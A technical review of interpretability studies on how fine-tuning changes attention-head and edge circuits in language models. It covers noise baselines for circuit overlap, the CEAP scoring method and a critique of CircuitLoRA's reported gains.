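The training data in that study was unrelated to the task, which could explain why the mechanism survived. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) instead trained GPT-2 small on the task they measured. They trained it for up to 100 epochs on 6,360 sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", which the model should complete with "Rebecca".

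The researchers measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. It was about 3.55 before tuning. They extracted a new circuit at each stage and also ran the original circuit inside the tuned model. They used the difference between the two circuits' results to estimate what the added components contribute.

| Epochs | Full model | New circuit | Due to added components | Circuit size (% of model) |
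|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 | 1.98 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 | 2.68 |

The circuit kept growing, but the additions mattered less and less. They supplied about 19% of the circuit's logit difference after three epochs and 1.5% after 100. Nearly all of the final improvement came from original heads that had become stronger. (The estimate may be too low. GPT-2 has backup heads that take over when others fail, and Chhabra and colleagues found that this self-repair grows with tuning. If someone removes the added heads, the old ones may partly fill in for them.)

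The new heads did the same kinds of work as the old ones, and some backup heads became regular ones. The direct contribution of one of them, head 10 in layer 10, to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Even the heads that push against the correct name became stronger. Tuning on general text had much less effect. A version of GPT-2 tuned on encyclopaedia articles had a logit difference of 3.46 and a circuit of 1.92%.

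The same study includes an experiment in which the model's behaviour reversed but node overlap would have shown little change, because the list of heads in the circuit stayed largely the same. The researchers trained the model on wrong answers, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". Within five epochs the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06, so the model now strongly preferred the wrong name. The change was mostly in the original circuit. Heads that used to copy the right name now copied the wrong one, and heads that had opposed the right name now opposed the wrong one.

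### Gating and rewiring in instruction-tuned models

Neither study counted edges before and after tuning, so neither could test the claim that edges change more than nodes. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, September 2026) is the most direct test so far. It compared the base versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B with their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained to follow requests.

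In their knowledge-conflict task, the prompt contains a false statement, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", and the model has to complete "Lionel Messi plays the sport of". It can follow the prompt or its stored knowledge. Some attention heads, called context heads, favour the answer in the prompt, and others, called memory heads, favour the stored fact.

Tuning changed this behaviour a great deal. The base models followed the false statement in 65–87% of cases, the tuned ones in only 22–37%. (The effect nearly vanished when the falsehood came in a longer passage with invented evidence. Both versions then followed it in at least 88% of cases.)

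The researchers asked whether such a shift comes from rewiring, in which largely different heads become important, or from gating, in which the same heads get new weights. They set the decision rule in advance, counting a Jaccard overlap above 0.6 as high and one below 0.3 as low. If behaviour has changed a lot, they classify the change as gating when node overlap is high and as rewiring when it is low. Edge overlap determines only the kind of gating, which is strict if edge overlap is high, "gating, rewired edges" if it is low, and ambiguous in between.

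The table gives the node overlap used for the verdict, then the edge overlap at five cut-offs. The verdict uses the top 50 edges.

| Model | Nodes | Top 10 edges | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

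Pandere and colleagues concluded that all three models show gating, which is strict in Llama and has ambiguous edges in Qwen and Gemma. This contradicts Wang and colleagues less than it seems to, because under the decision rule, stable nodes with changing edges count as a form of gating, and no result for the edges could have changed the conclusion.

Whether Qwen's node overlap counts as high or ambiguous also depends on the threshold, because it is just above the 0.6 cutoff. The overlap is the average of the figures for the ten strongest context heads (0.67) and the ten strongest memory heads (0.54), and one more replaced head in either list would have put it below 0.6.

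The edge verdict depends on the cut-off. With the top 10 edges, all three models would count as high. The researchers write that all three would count as low with the top 1,000, but this is a mistake, because 0.35–0.47 is above their threshold of 0.3. No cut-off in the table gives "rewired edges" for any model. A different cut-off would still have changed the verdict, either from ambiguous to strict gating for Qwen and Gemma or from strict gating to ambiguous for Llama.

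### Nodes against edges, with equal selection

These figures allow a fairer comparison of nodes and edges than the change rates do, because the researchers selected a subset of each. When the same number of each is compared, neither is consistently more stable. On the short false statements, the top 20 heads overlap more than the top 20 edges in Llama (0.67 against 0.60) and Gemma (0.82 against 0.48), but less in Qwen (0.54 against 0.60).

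But 20 edges are a far smaller share of the total than 20 heads, because the models have 272–672 heads and 87,000–390,000 edges. Comparing similar shares makes more sense, because two random selections then have the same expected overlap. Ten heads are 1.5–3.7% of all heads, and 1,000 edges are roughly 0.3–1.1% of all edges. At these sizes, the heads overlap by 0.67–0.82 and the edges by 0.35–0.47.

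Edges seem to change more than nodes here, and the crowding of edges on nodes cannot be the reason. The gap could come from measurement, because the researchers ranked heads with a simple gradient score and edges with EAP-IG, and single edges have smaller effects that are harder to rank reliably. They showed that the overlaps are far above those of random sets but, like Wang and colleagues, did not check how large the gap is without any tuning.

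The evidence that the same heads matter is stronger because it includes interventions. Suppressing the five strongest context heads made the models follow the false statement much less often, while suppressing random heads from the same half of the network had almost no effect.

| Model | Base: before suppression | Base: change | Tuned: before suppression | Tuned: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% | −31 points | 26% | −10 points |
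| Qwen-2.5-3B | 65% | −41 points | 22% | −12 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87% | −83 points | 37% | −34 points |

The effects look much smaller in the tuned models because those models rarely followed the false statement to begin with. Relative to the starting rate, suppression removed 46% of the behaviour in base Llama and 38% in tuned Llama, 64% and 55% in Qwen, and 95% and 92% in Gemma. The context heads are nearly as important after tuning as before. The memory heads had weaker effects, which in Llama were no larger than those of some random sets of heads.

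The important heads also stayed in the upper half of the network, and their median position moved by at most two layers. However, the researchers gave both the base and tuned models plain text, without the chat format that tuned models normally receive. Using the same format makes the models easier to compare, but it may also make the tuned models behave more like their base versions than they do in normal use.

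### Using one version's circuit in the other

Pandere and colleagues expect tools built on a base model, such as methods that steer single heads, to also work on its tuned version. They did not test this, but a June 2026 study tested something similar.

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Their prompts mention a number on a slot machine, then ask an unrelated numerical question with nine possible answers. The slot machine number is either lower or higher than the right answer. They used EAP-IG to extract circuits from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the top 5% of edges.

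The base and tuned versions shared 64–66% of these edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.47–0.49. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high numbers shared 66–71%. Tuning therefore changed the circuit only slightly more than switching from a low number to a high one did. That comparison makes the effect of tuning look small, although the model may also use somewhat different mechanisms for low and high numbers.

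Circuits that shared edges were not always interchangeable. With low numbers, the base Qwen model's own circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92, but the tuned model's circuit had only 0.29 when used in the base model. In the tuned Llama model, faithfulness fell from 0.41 with its own circuit to 0.17 with the base model's. With high numbers, swapping circuits mostly worked, and in the base Llama model the tuned model's circuit had higher faithfulness than the base model's own (1.00 against 0.86).

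Owusu and colleagues conclude that circuits transfer well between low and high numbers but less reliably across tuning. The contrast is less clear at this circuit size, and small circuits seem to be fragile even within one model. The tuned Qwen model had a faithfulness of 1.07 on high numbers with the matching circuit and 0.46 with its own low-number circuit. On low numbers, the tuned Llama model had a faithfulness of 0.81 with its high-number circuit and 0.41 with its low-number circuit.

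Across all circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to the whole model, circuits from the other version had an average faithfulness of 0.90–0.99 (counting values above 1 as 1), compared with 0.25–0.33 for random edges. An engineer could probably use a base model's circuit as a rough guide to the tuned model's circuit, but not as an exact list of its top edges.

### Reasoning models and new heads

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) argue in *Thinking Sparks!* that training for long, step-by-step reasoning changes circuits more than instruction tuning does, and that new attention heads emerge. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and extracted circuits on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. The original model's circuit had 56 heads.

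The number of new heads depended on the training method. A version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model whose written solutions it learned from, had 32 new heads. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions added 34. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers, added 19 or 20, depending on the problems used. Most new heads persisted during supervised fine-tuning, but during reinforcement learning they appeared and disappeared as the reward changed.

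Reinforcement learning may not inherently change circuits less, though. The main supervised run used a learning rate 40 times that of the reinforcement learning run on the same collection of problems, and smaller weight changes usually alter a circuit less.

A more serious problem is that the researchers used different prompts to find the circuits before and after tuning. For the original model, they used one of its own answers as the clean text and a reasoning model's answer as the corrupted one. For the tuned models, they did the reverse. Some of the new heads may therefore result from the different style of the text rather than from a change in the weights.

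Another of their experiments shows that the prompt can have this effect. A marker in the prompt determines whether Qwen3-8B answers with or without written reasoning. Its circuit contained many more heads when reasoning was off, although the weights were the same.

Switching off some of the new heads gave mixed results. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 30.0% to 26.6% on AIME 2024, a loss of one problem out of 30. The 7-billion-parameter version improved from 40.0% to 53.3%.

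In the untuned 1.5-billion-parameter model, switching off the supposedly new reasoning heads lowered the score from 13.3% to 9.0%, so they were already useful before the training that is said to have produced them. A head can be active and still be left out of the circuit because its edges scored below the cut-off.

Park and colleagues removed heads by setting their output to zero, which can also damage a model by giving later layers unfamiliar inputs. In a pilot test, they replaced the outputs with averages instead. Removing either new or original heads then lowered the score on another competition from roughly 60% to 50%.

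*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) examines how strong edges are rather than which edges make up the circuit. It compares four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, before and after further training. Each node in the graph is a whole attention layer or MLP. The study scores edges with a version of EAP that estimates the effect of removing a signal entirely, and uses only problems that both models in a pair solved.

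The average edge score mostly rose in the three pairs that used online reinforcement learning, where the model learns from answers it produces during training. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it rose by 13% in DeepSeek-Math and 20% in Mistral when the researchers used the longest stretch of text. The scores also became less concentrated on a few edges. The fourth pair used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and its average score fell by 1%.

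The scores have no common scale, so this apparent strengthening across much of the network may not be real. The scores estimate changes in the loss, which Zhang and colleagues computed on each model's own text. A model with a different level of confidence can therefore have larger scores everywhere, even if the relative importance of its internal pathways is the same. The contrast with DPO is also uncertain, because only one pair of models used it. The researchers did not compare sets of top edges, so their results are compatible with both a stable circuit and a heavily rewired one.

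### Why the conclusions differ

Part of the disagreement between the studies is over terminology, and their results are closer than their titles suggest once they are put on the same scale. The first two overlaps in this table follow from the published head counts.

| Study | Items compared | Jaccard overlap | Researchers' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | heads | at most 0.41 | existing mechanism enhanced |
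| Park and colleagues | heads | about 0.42 | new heads emerge |
| Pandere and colleagues | top heads | 0.60–0.82 | gating |
| Pandere and colleagues | top 50 edges | 0.39–0.61 | strict or ambiguous gating |
| Owusu and colleagues | top 5% of edges | 0.47–0.49 | different edges matter most |

The two studies with the lowest head overlap reported almost the same figure but drew opposite conclusions. One emphasised that the original heads kept their functions and the other that many heads were new, though both can be true of the same model.

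Real differences remain, and the model's ability before tuning probably explains some of them. GPT-2 could already name the recipient of an object, and tuning mainly strengthened the heads involved. In the knowledge conflicts, the base models could already produce either answer, so tuning only had to change which was more likely. Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues saw larger changes on tasks that their models mostly failed before tuning. Park and colleagues found that reinforcement learning activated many more new heads in Llama-3.2-1B than in Qwen, and they suspect this is because Llama was weaker at mathematics. But the models and tasks differ in other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive.

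How circuits change depends less on the type of tuning than one might expect. Goat, tuned with LoRA, and FLoat, tuned without it, had almost the same faithfulness and the same number of heads in their new circuits. Training directly on the task doesn't necessarily rewire a model either, since GPT-2's old circuit still produced most of the answer after 100 epochs.

The amount of change a study finds depends on how many edges it includes. Pandere and colleagues based their conclusion on 50 edges, while Wang and colleagues kept 5% of all edges, which amounts to thousands. In the knowledge-conflict circuits, overlap was lower at 1,000 edges than at 10 in every model. Studies that include more weak edges will therefore tend to report more change, at least in this range. The trend must eventually reverse, because two circuits that each contain every edge are identical.

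The choice of metric matters most when deciding where to place adapters, because a count of changed edges leaves out those that only become stronger. In GPT-2, strengthening existing heads produced nearly all of the final improvement. If the same holds elsewhere, a method that gives more capacity to the layers with the most new and deleted edges may be based on the least important part of the change.

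## How much circuits differ when nothing has been tuned

Researchers who find that half of a circuit's edges differ after fine-tuning need a baseline for how many would differ between two extractions from the same model. EAP-IG gives the same circuit whenever the model, prompts and settings are the same, so the second extraction has to vary something that should not matter, such as which prompts are sampled. Several studies from 2026 did this and found that the circuits often differed about as much as circuits from before and after fine-tuning do.

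### New prompts, same model

Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three tasks: subject–verb agreement, naming the person who receives an object, and completing a range of years with a later year. For each model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap samples, each the same size as the original set of prompts and drawn from it at random with repeats allowed. They extracted a circuit from each sample and computed the Jaccard overlap of the edges for every pair of circuits.

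The average overlap was 0.56. This includes 1.00 for GPT-2 on subject–verb agreement, where the circuit had only one edge. The other published combinations of model and task ranged from 0.33 to 0.69 and averaged 0.50. Instruction tuning hardly affected stability, with an average overlap of 0.49 for the base Llama model and 0.45 for the tuned one.

Average overlap was higher with newly generated prompts (0.79) and paraphrased prompts (0.80) than with bootstrap samples. One reason may be that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some repeated, so it holds less information than a fresh set of the same size. But the bootstrap circuits were also much worse. On the recipient task in Llama, they disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from fresh prompts, so the bootstrap and fresh-prompt tests probably differ in more than how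 the prompts were drawn.

Most of these circuits had fewer than 35 edges, while those of Wang and colleagues had thousands. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match. It covers five Pythia models, including Pythia-1.4B, the main model in the arithmetic experiments. Each model reads a series of random words, then sees the first few again and has to produce the word that followed them. The paper uses ACDC, which patches edges one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output.

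They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control condition. For each condition, they extracted circuits from three independent sets of prompts. The table gives the average edge overlap between circuits from the same band and between circuits from different bands.

| Model | Edges kept | Same band, new prompts | Different bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 |
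| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits for copying rare and common words have an overlap of 0.366. New prompts from the same frequency band already reduce the overlap to 0.385, so word frequency accounts for only 0.019 of the difference. The 0.366 alone therefore does not show that the model copies rare and common words through different connections. A study of fine-tuning also needs to subtract the difference that new prompts produce on their own.

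These overlaps can be converted into the change rate that Wang and colleagues use. For two circuits of equal size with Jaccard overlap J, the change rate is 2(1 − J)/(1 + J). An overlap of 0.385 gives a change rate of 89%, and an overlap of 0.8, which Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, gives 22%. Researchers who drew new prompts at every checkpoint could therefore measure a considerable change rate even if the model's weights stayed the same.

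If Wang and colleagues used the same held-out problems at every checkpoint, an unchanged model would have had a change rate of zero. The baseline still matters because it indicates whether a different few hundred problems of the same kind would have produced the same list of changed edges.

### From small score changes to new edges

Part of the variation comes from real differences between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues patched every edge in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. Some variation is expected because an effect depends on both the clean and the corrupted prompt. In the task with years, the corrupted prompt always has a year ending in 01, so patching an edge that carries the year should change little if the clean year ends in 02, and much more if it ends in 87. The gradient estimate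 used in plain EAP added noise, and the standard deviation then often exceeded the mean.

Small differences in these scores become new edges in three steps:

1. Researchers average each edge's score over their prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 400 prompts leave an error of about 5%. For weak edges the error can be far larger relative to the score, because positive and negative effects cancel out in the average.
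2. They rank the edges. An error of 5% rarely matters near the top, where scores are far apart, but further down it can move an edge by hundreds of places.
3. They apply the cut-off and compare the circuits. Every edge that slips below the cut-off adds two differences, itself and its replacement.

Suppose a circuit has 10,000 edges, and noise determines the order of the 2,000 ranked just above the cut-off and the 2,000 ranked just below it. With a new sample, about 1,000 edges drop out and 1,000 others replace them. The two circuits then share 9,000 of the 11,000 edges found in either one, an overlap of 0.82.

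The same steps also magnify real changes. Fine-tuning could shift many weak edges slightly and produce high turnover without giving the model a new mechanism. A claim of rewiring therefore needs more than a difference above the noise level.

### CEAP

One remedy is to make the scores less noisy. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose CEAP, or conductance-based edge attribution patching. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an edge's activation, as if the activation changed at a constant speed between the corrupted and the clean input. CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step:

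score = Σ g_k · (a_k+1 − a_k), summed over k = 0, …, m − 1

Here a_k is the activation at step k, g_k is the gradient with respect to it, and m is the number of steps.

In an example from their proof, the activation of edge A changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, while the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. Patching A would change the output by 2/3, which is the score CEAP gives. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.11. The activation of edge B changes by 1 in each step with a constant gradient of 1/3, so both methods give it the correct score of 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks A above B, although patching B would change the output more.

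Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks edges correctly whenever the output is a sum of separate branches, and that EAP-IG can fail even then. Real transformers also combine signals in other ways, so the proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking in them. The researchers therefore compared the methods on four samples of 1,000 prompts per dataset, in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. CEAP reduced the effect of the sample but did not remove it. Its circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits did, and were about equally faithful.

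### Sentence patterns and analytic settings

Circuits can differ because the model handles different phrasings differently, and better scores do not remove that difference. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups of sentence patterns, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups.

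In one case, the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 edges, the circuit for "The teachers the parent" had 754, and their overlap was 0.13. The first circuit favoured the wrong form of the verb when used on the second prompt.

They also tested small models trained to write code, keeping about 5.2% of the edges, close to the 5% that Wang and colleagues kept. In the two ordinary models, circuits for different code patterns overlapped by 0.37–0.42. Models trained to have few non-zero weights also used different circuits for different patterns.

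The overlap of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts is consistent with this because Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over a whole dataset, which hides differences between single prompts as long as the mix of patterns stays similar. A study that compares circuits before and after tuning should therefore use the same mix both times. Even then, tuning could strengthen the model's response to one pattern and lift that pattern's edges above the cut-off, which would change the measured circuit even though each pattern still uses its old one.

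The circuit found also depends on the method's settings. On the recipient task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found a 20-edge circuit when EAP-IG interpolated between inputs and a 5-edge circuit when it interpolated between activations. The two circuits shared only one edge. On subject–verb agreement in the tuned Llama model, the circuits overlapped more, sharing 17 edges out of 24 and 25.

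*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) went much further, running 15,840 combinations of settings on the recipient task in GPT-2 small. The settings included the scoring method, how edges were removed, the corrupted prompts, the performance measure and the threshold for circuit size. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. Edge overlap between pairs of these circuits averaged 0.14, with a median of 0.04.

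Much of this disagreement comes from differences in size, because the circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges. Nearly a fifth of all pairs compare a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one, and such a pair cannot overlap by more than 0.001. A before-and-after study also keeps its settings fixed, so 0.14 is not its noise level. The result is mainly a reason not to compare overlap figures from studies that use different methods.

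Mahale's analysis of layers is more relevant to adapters. It classifies each circuit by whether early, middle or late layers dominate. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs fell into different classes. All of these pairs were circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer. Within each of the larger sizes, 5,000 and 10,000 edges, every circuit fell into the same class.

### Different edges, same work

If two circuits with different edges do the same work, we can infer little about the mechanism from their low overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether such circuits do the same work by running each one on prompts from another draw of the same frequency band. Average accuracy was 99.0–101.7% of the accuracy on the circuit's own draw. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges recurred in all three extractions, yet the circuits worked equally well.

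The circuits for different bands were also largely interchangeable. Edges found in only one condition raised accuracy in other conditions 81–97% as much as in their own. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

The researchers then checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token determines whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one. In six models, they switched off components and confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

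These results depend mainly on ACDC. When limited to the number of edges ACDC kept, the EAP-IG circuits in Pythia-1.4B got 2% of the copying prompts right, and they needed five times as many edges to reach 60%. At larger sizes, EAP-IG circuits worked about as well on other bands as on their own, with a difference of at most 4.6 percentage points.

Mahale disputes that different circuits behave the same way. Agreement between circuits on which prompts they answered correctly was only 0.015 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the smallest circuits barely performed the task, so low agreement among them is unsurprising, but kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy was about 95%. Accurate circuits made their few mistakes on different prompts, so equal accuracy does not prove that two circuits compute the answer in the same way. However,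 the experiments of Bayat Makou and colleagues are a closer comparison for a study that keeps its settings fixed.

### Nested circuits and training seeds

Fine-tuning has random elements, such as the starting weights of a LoRA adapter. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports results from three random seeds for each of eight models and four tasks. Its method tries to concentrate a behaviour in as few edges as possible by repeatedly removing the weakest edges and training a LoRA adapter to restore the original model's output.

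On the recipient task, the median Jaccard overlap between seeds was 0.53, but the median containment (the share of the smaller circuit's edges that also appear in the larger one) was 0.93. On the other three tasks, Jaccard overlap was 0.68–0.83 and containment was 0.89–0.95.

The two measures differ because the circuits have different sizes. If the larger circuit has q times as many edges as the smaller one, and c is the containment, then

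J = c / (1 + q − c)

A circuit of 100 edges that shares 93 of them with a circuit of 169 has a Jaccard overlap of 93/176, or 0.53. If both circuits had 100 edges and shared 93, the overlap would be 0.87. A circuit that lies entirely inside one twice its size has an overlap of 0.5, even though no edge has replaced another.

Nesting can also affect before-and-after comparisons. Senthil Kumar also trained ordinary LoRA adapters on the tasks and then looked for the smallest circuit that performed nearly as well as the full model. These circuits were about half the size of those in the untuned models, so the Jaccard overlap could be at most about 0.5, even if tuning had only made some edges unnecessary. Circuits can also grow with tuning, as Prakash and colleagues found for the head circuits in Goat and FLoat.

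This objection does not apply to Wang and colleagues, who kept 5% of the edges at every checkpoint. Their circuits should all have been about the same size, so the turnover cannot be explained by smaller circuits nested inside larger ones. It could still be explained by edges near the cut-off moving in and out of the circuit.

The seed figures are also limited as a baseline for ordinary fine-tuning. Each seed produces a new adapter, so the figures combine differences in training with differences in extraction, and the training is designed to shrink circuits. A study of ordinary fine-tuning would need to measure its own variation between seeds.

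### Controls for a before-and-after study

Four controls would separate most of these effects.

| Control | What to compare | Evidence of real change |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts, same model | Several circuits from the untuned model and several from the tuned one | Overlap is clearly lower between the models than within either |
| Second training seed | Two models tuned on the same data | The same edges or layers change in both |
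| Several cut-offs | Overlap and containment at sizes from very small to large | The difference from the same-model baseline persists across sizes |
| Old circuit in the new model | Its performance there, against the new circuit and random edges | It does much worse than the new circuit on the same prompts |

The controls work best together. For example, in Pandere and colleagues' comparison of instruction-tuned models, the conclusion about edges depended on the cut-off. A same-model baseline at each cut-off would have shown where the overlap fell below the noise level.

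The test of the old circuit must keep only the chosen edges. Some researchers keep every outgoing connection of the chosen components, which lets information travel along edges outside the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the edges common to all conditions in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher than with the chosen edges alone. An old circuit tested this way could seem to work in the tuned model even if most of its edges had become useless.

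Wang and colleagues test robustness by repeating the extraction on altered problems, which provides part of the first control but none of the other three. Some alterations turn addition into subtraction, so the test mixes sampling noise with real differences between operations. It also uses a random network as its benchmark, when the relevant comparison is with the overlap before and after tuning.

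### Evidence that survives the noise

This noise makes a low edge overlap alone weaker evidence of rewiring. In the studies of instruction tuning, overlaps were 0.35–0.47 for the top 1,000 edges and 0.47–0.49 for the top 5%. Overlaps were similar in untuned models when only the prompts changed, and within single models in the anchoring study. The studies used different models, tasks and methods, so this similarity doesn't show that tuning left the edges unchanged.

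The slowdown in circuit changes that Wang and colleagues observed is harder to dismiss as noise. Noise of constant size would produce about the same number of changes throughout the run, so at least some of the early changes are probably real. But the noise could also have fallen, because circuits can become more stable as a model learns. Chen and colleagues saw this in one run.

Experiments that test what a circuit does are the strongest evidence because they do not depend on counting edges. Such experiments by Ou and colleagues on circuit layouts, and by Prakash and colleagues on the original heads in Goat, suggest that further training can improve old components and also make new connections useful.

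The exact list of changed edges, which circuit-guided adapters depend on, is much less certain. Totals for whole layers may be more reliable, since random errors partly cancel across many edges. Researchers could check this with little effort by ranking the layers twice, using different prompts each time, and seeing whether the same layers rank highest.

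## A trial of larger adapters on the layers whose edges changed

CircuitLoRA requires only a ranking of the layers, not an exact list of changed edges. Wang and colleagues assumed that the edges whose scores change most during fine-tuning are key to learning the task, and that the layers containing them could therefore benefit from more capacity. They tested this on Pythia-1.4B with the same arithmetic problems they had used to track circuits.

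### How the method chooses layers

The method trains the model twice:

1. Fine-tune the model on the task.
2. Extract one circuit from the untuned model and one from the tuned model.
3. Compute how much each edge's score changed, and add up the changes in each layer.
4. Pick the five of the 24 layers with the highest totals, which Wang and colleagues call critical layers.
5. Go back to the untuned model, put adapters of rank 32 on the critical layers and rank 8 on the other 19, and train again.

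Suppose one layer has three edges whose scores go from 0.30 to 0.45, from 0.10 to 0.02 and from 0 to 0.12. The absolute changes add up to 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.35. Another layer's edges go from 0.40 to 0.42, from 0.05 to 0.05 and from 0.02 to 0.03, for a total of 0.03. The first layer ranks higher, although the second contains one of the strongest edges.

These totals include edges that only become stronger, which a count of new and deleted edges would miss. An edge that drifts across the cut-off adds very little, provided that the sum includes its scores on both sides.

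The paper's outline of the algorithm doesn't specify which layer an edge belongs to. An edge from layer 5 to layer 15 could count towards layer 5, layer 15 or both. If edges count only towards the receiving layer, the last layer of Pythia-1.4B has about 19,000 possible edges and the first has fewer than 100, so even random score changes would favour late layers. If edges count towards both layers, every layer has about 19,000 possible edges and this bias disappears.

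Another difficulty is that the scores before and after tuning have no common scale. If tuning doubled every score, each edge's change would equal its original score, and the method would pick the layers that were already most important. The first training run would then contribute nothing to the choice. Comparing the method's picks with a ranking of the layers by their scores in the untuned model would show how often this happens.

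### Results on nine tasks

Wang and colleagues compared CircuitLoRA with uniform LoRA, full fine-tuning and RandomLoRA. RandomLoRA is a control that gives rank 32 to five randomly chosen layers and rank 8 to the rest, so it has exactly as many trainable parameters as CircuitLoRA. On average, five random layers include only one of the five critical ones.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, which the researchers describe as the mean of five runs with different random seeds. (The bottom row is the writer's own calculation, as are the averages, differences and parameter counts in the rest of the discussion.)

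| Task | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning | RandomLoRA 8/32 | CircuitLoRA 8/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add/subtract, up to 100 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 97.4 | 96.8 | 95.7 | 96.9 |
| Add/subtract, up to 200 | 86.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 90.4 |
| Add/subtract, up to 300 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 80.5 | 79.2 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| Add/subtract, up to 400 | 73.1 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 77.9 |
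| Add/subtract, up to 500 | 64.3 | 68.3 | 69.7 | 63.6 | 63.7 | 70.6 |
| Multiply/divide | 94.25 | 95.5 | 96.25 | 95.75 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Sequences | 79.6 | 83.4 | 92.7 | 91.5 | 81.7 | 92.2 |
| Least common multiple | 91.2 | 91.2 | 92.8 | 91.4 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| Linear functions | 96.8 | 97.3 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 97.7 | 99.4 |
| Mean | 84.4 | 86.3 | 88.5 | 87.1 | 84.8 | 88.7 |

CircuitLoRA beat RandomLoRA on all nine tasks. It also beat full fine-tuning on seven, but probably not because training fewer parameters is better. Full fine-tuning may not have finished learning, since it used very low learning rates (4e-6 to 8e-6) and ran for at most about 500 updates. On addition and subtraction up to 500, full fine-tuning did slightly worse than rank-8 LoRA.

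### Where the 2.46 points come from

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.46% over standard LoRA with a comparable number of parameters. This figure is in percentage points of accuracy, since it matches the average difference between CircuitLoRA and rank-16 LoRA over the nine tasks (22.2/9, or about 2.47).

The sequences task accounts for 8.8 of the 22.2 points, and without it the average gain is 1.7 points. Uniform LoRA also improved by 9.3 points on this task when its rank went from 16 to 32, so CircuitLoRA only matched the larger uniform adapters there.

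On addition and subtraction, CircuitLoRA gained 4.3 points with numbers up to 300 and 2.3 with numbers up to 500, but nothing with numbers up to 400. There is no obvious reason why larger adapters on the critical layers would help with the narrower and wider ranges but not the one in between, so some of these differences probably come from chance or from the training settings.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on the comparison:

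| CircuitLoRA 8/32 against | Mean difference | Tasks on which CircuitLoRA is ahead | CircuitLoRA's trainable parameters, relative to the other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | +2.5 points | 8, with one tie | 81% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.25 points | 4 | 41% |
| RandomLoRA 8/32 | +4.0 points | 9 | 100% |

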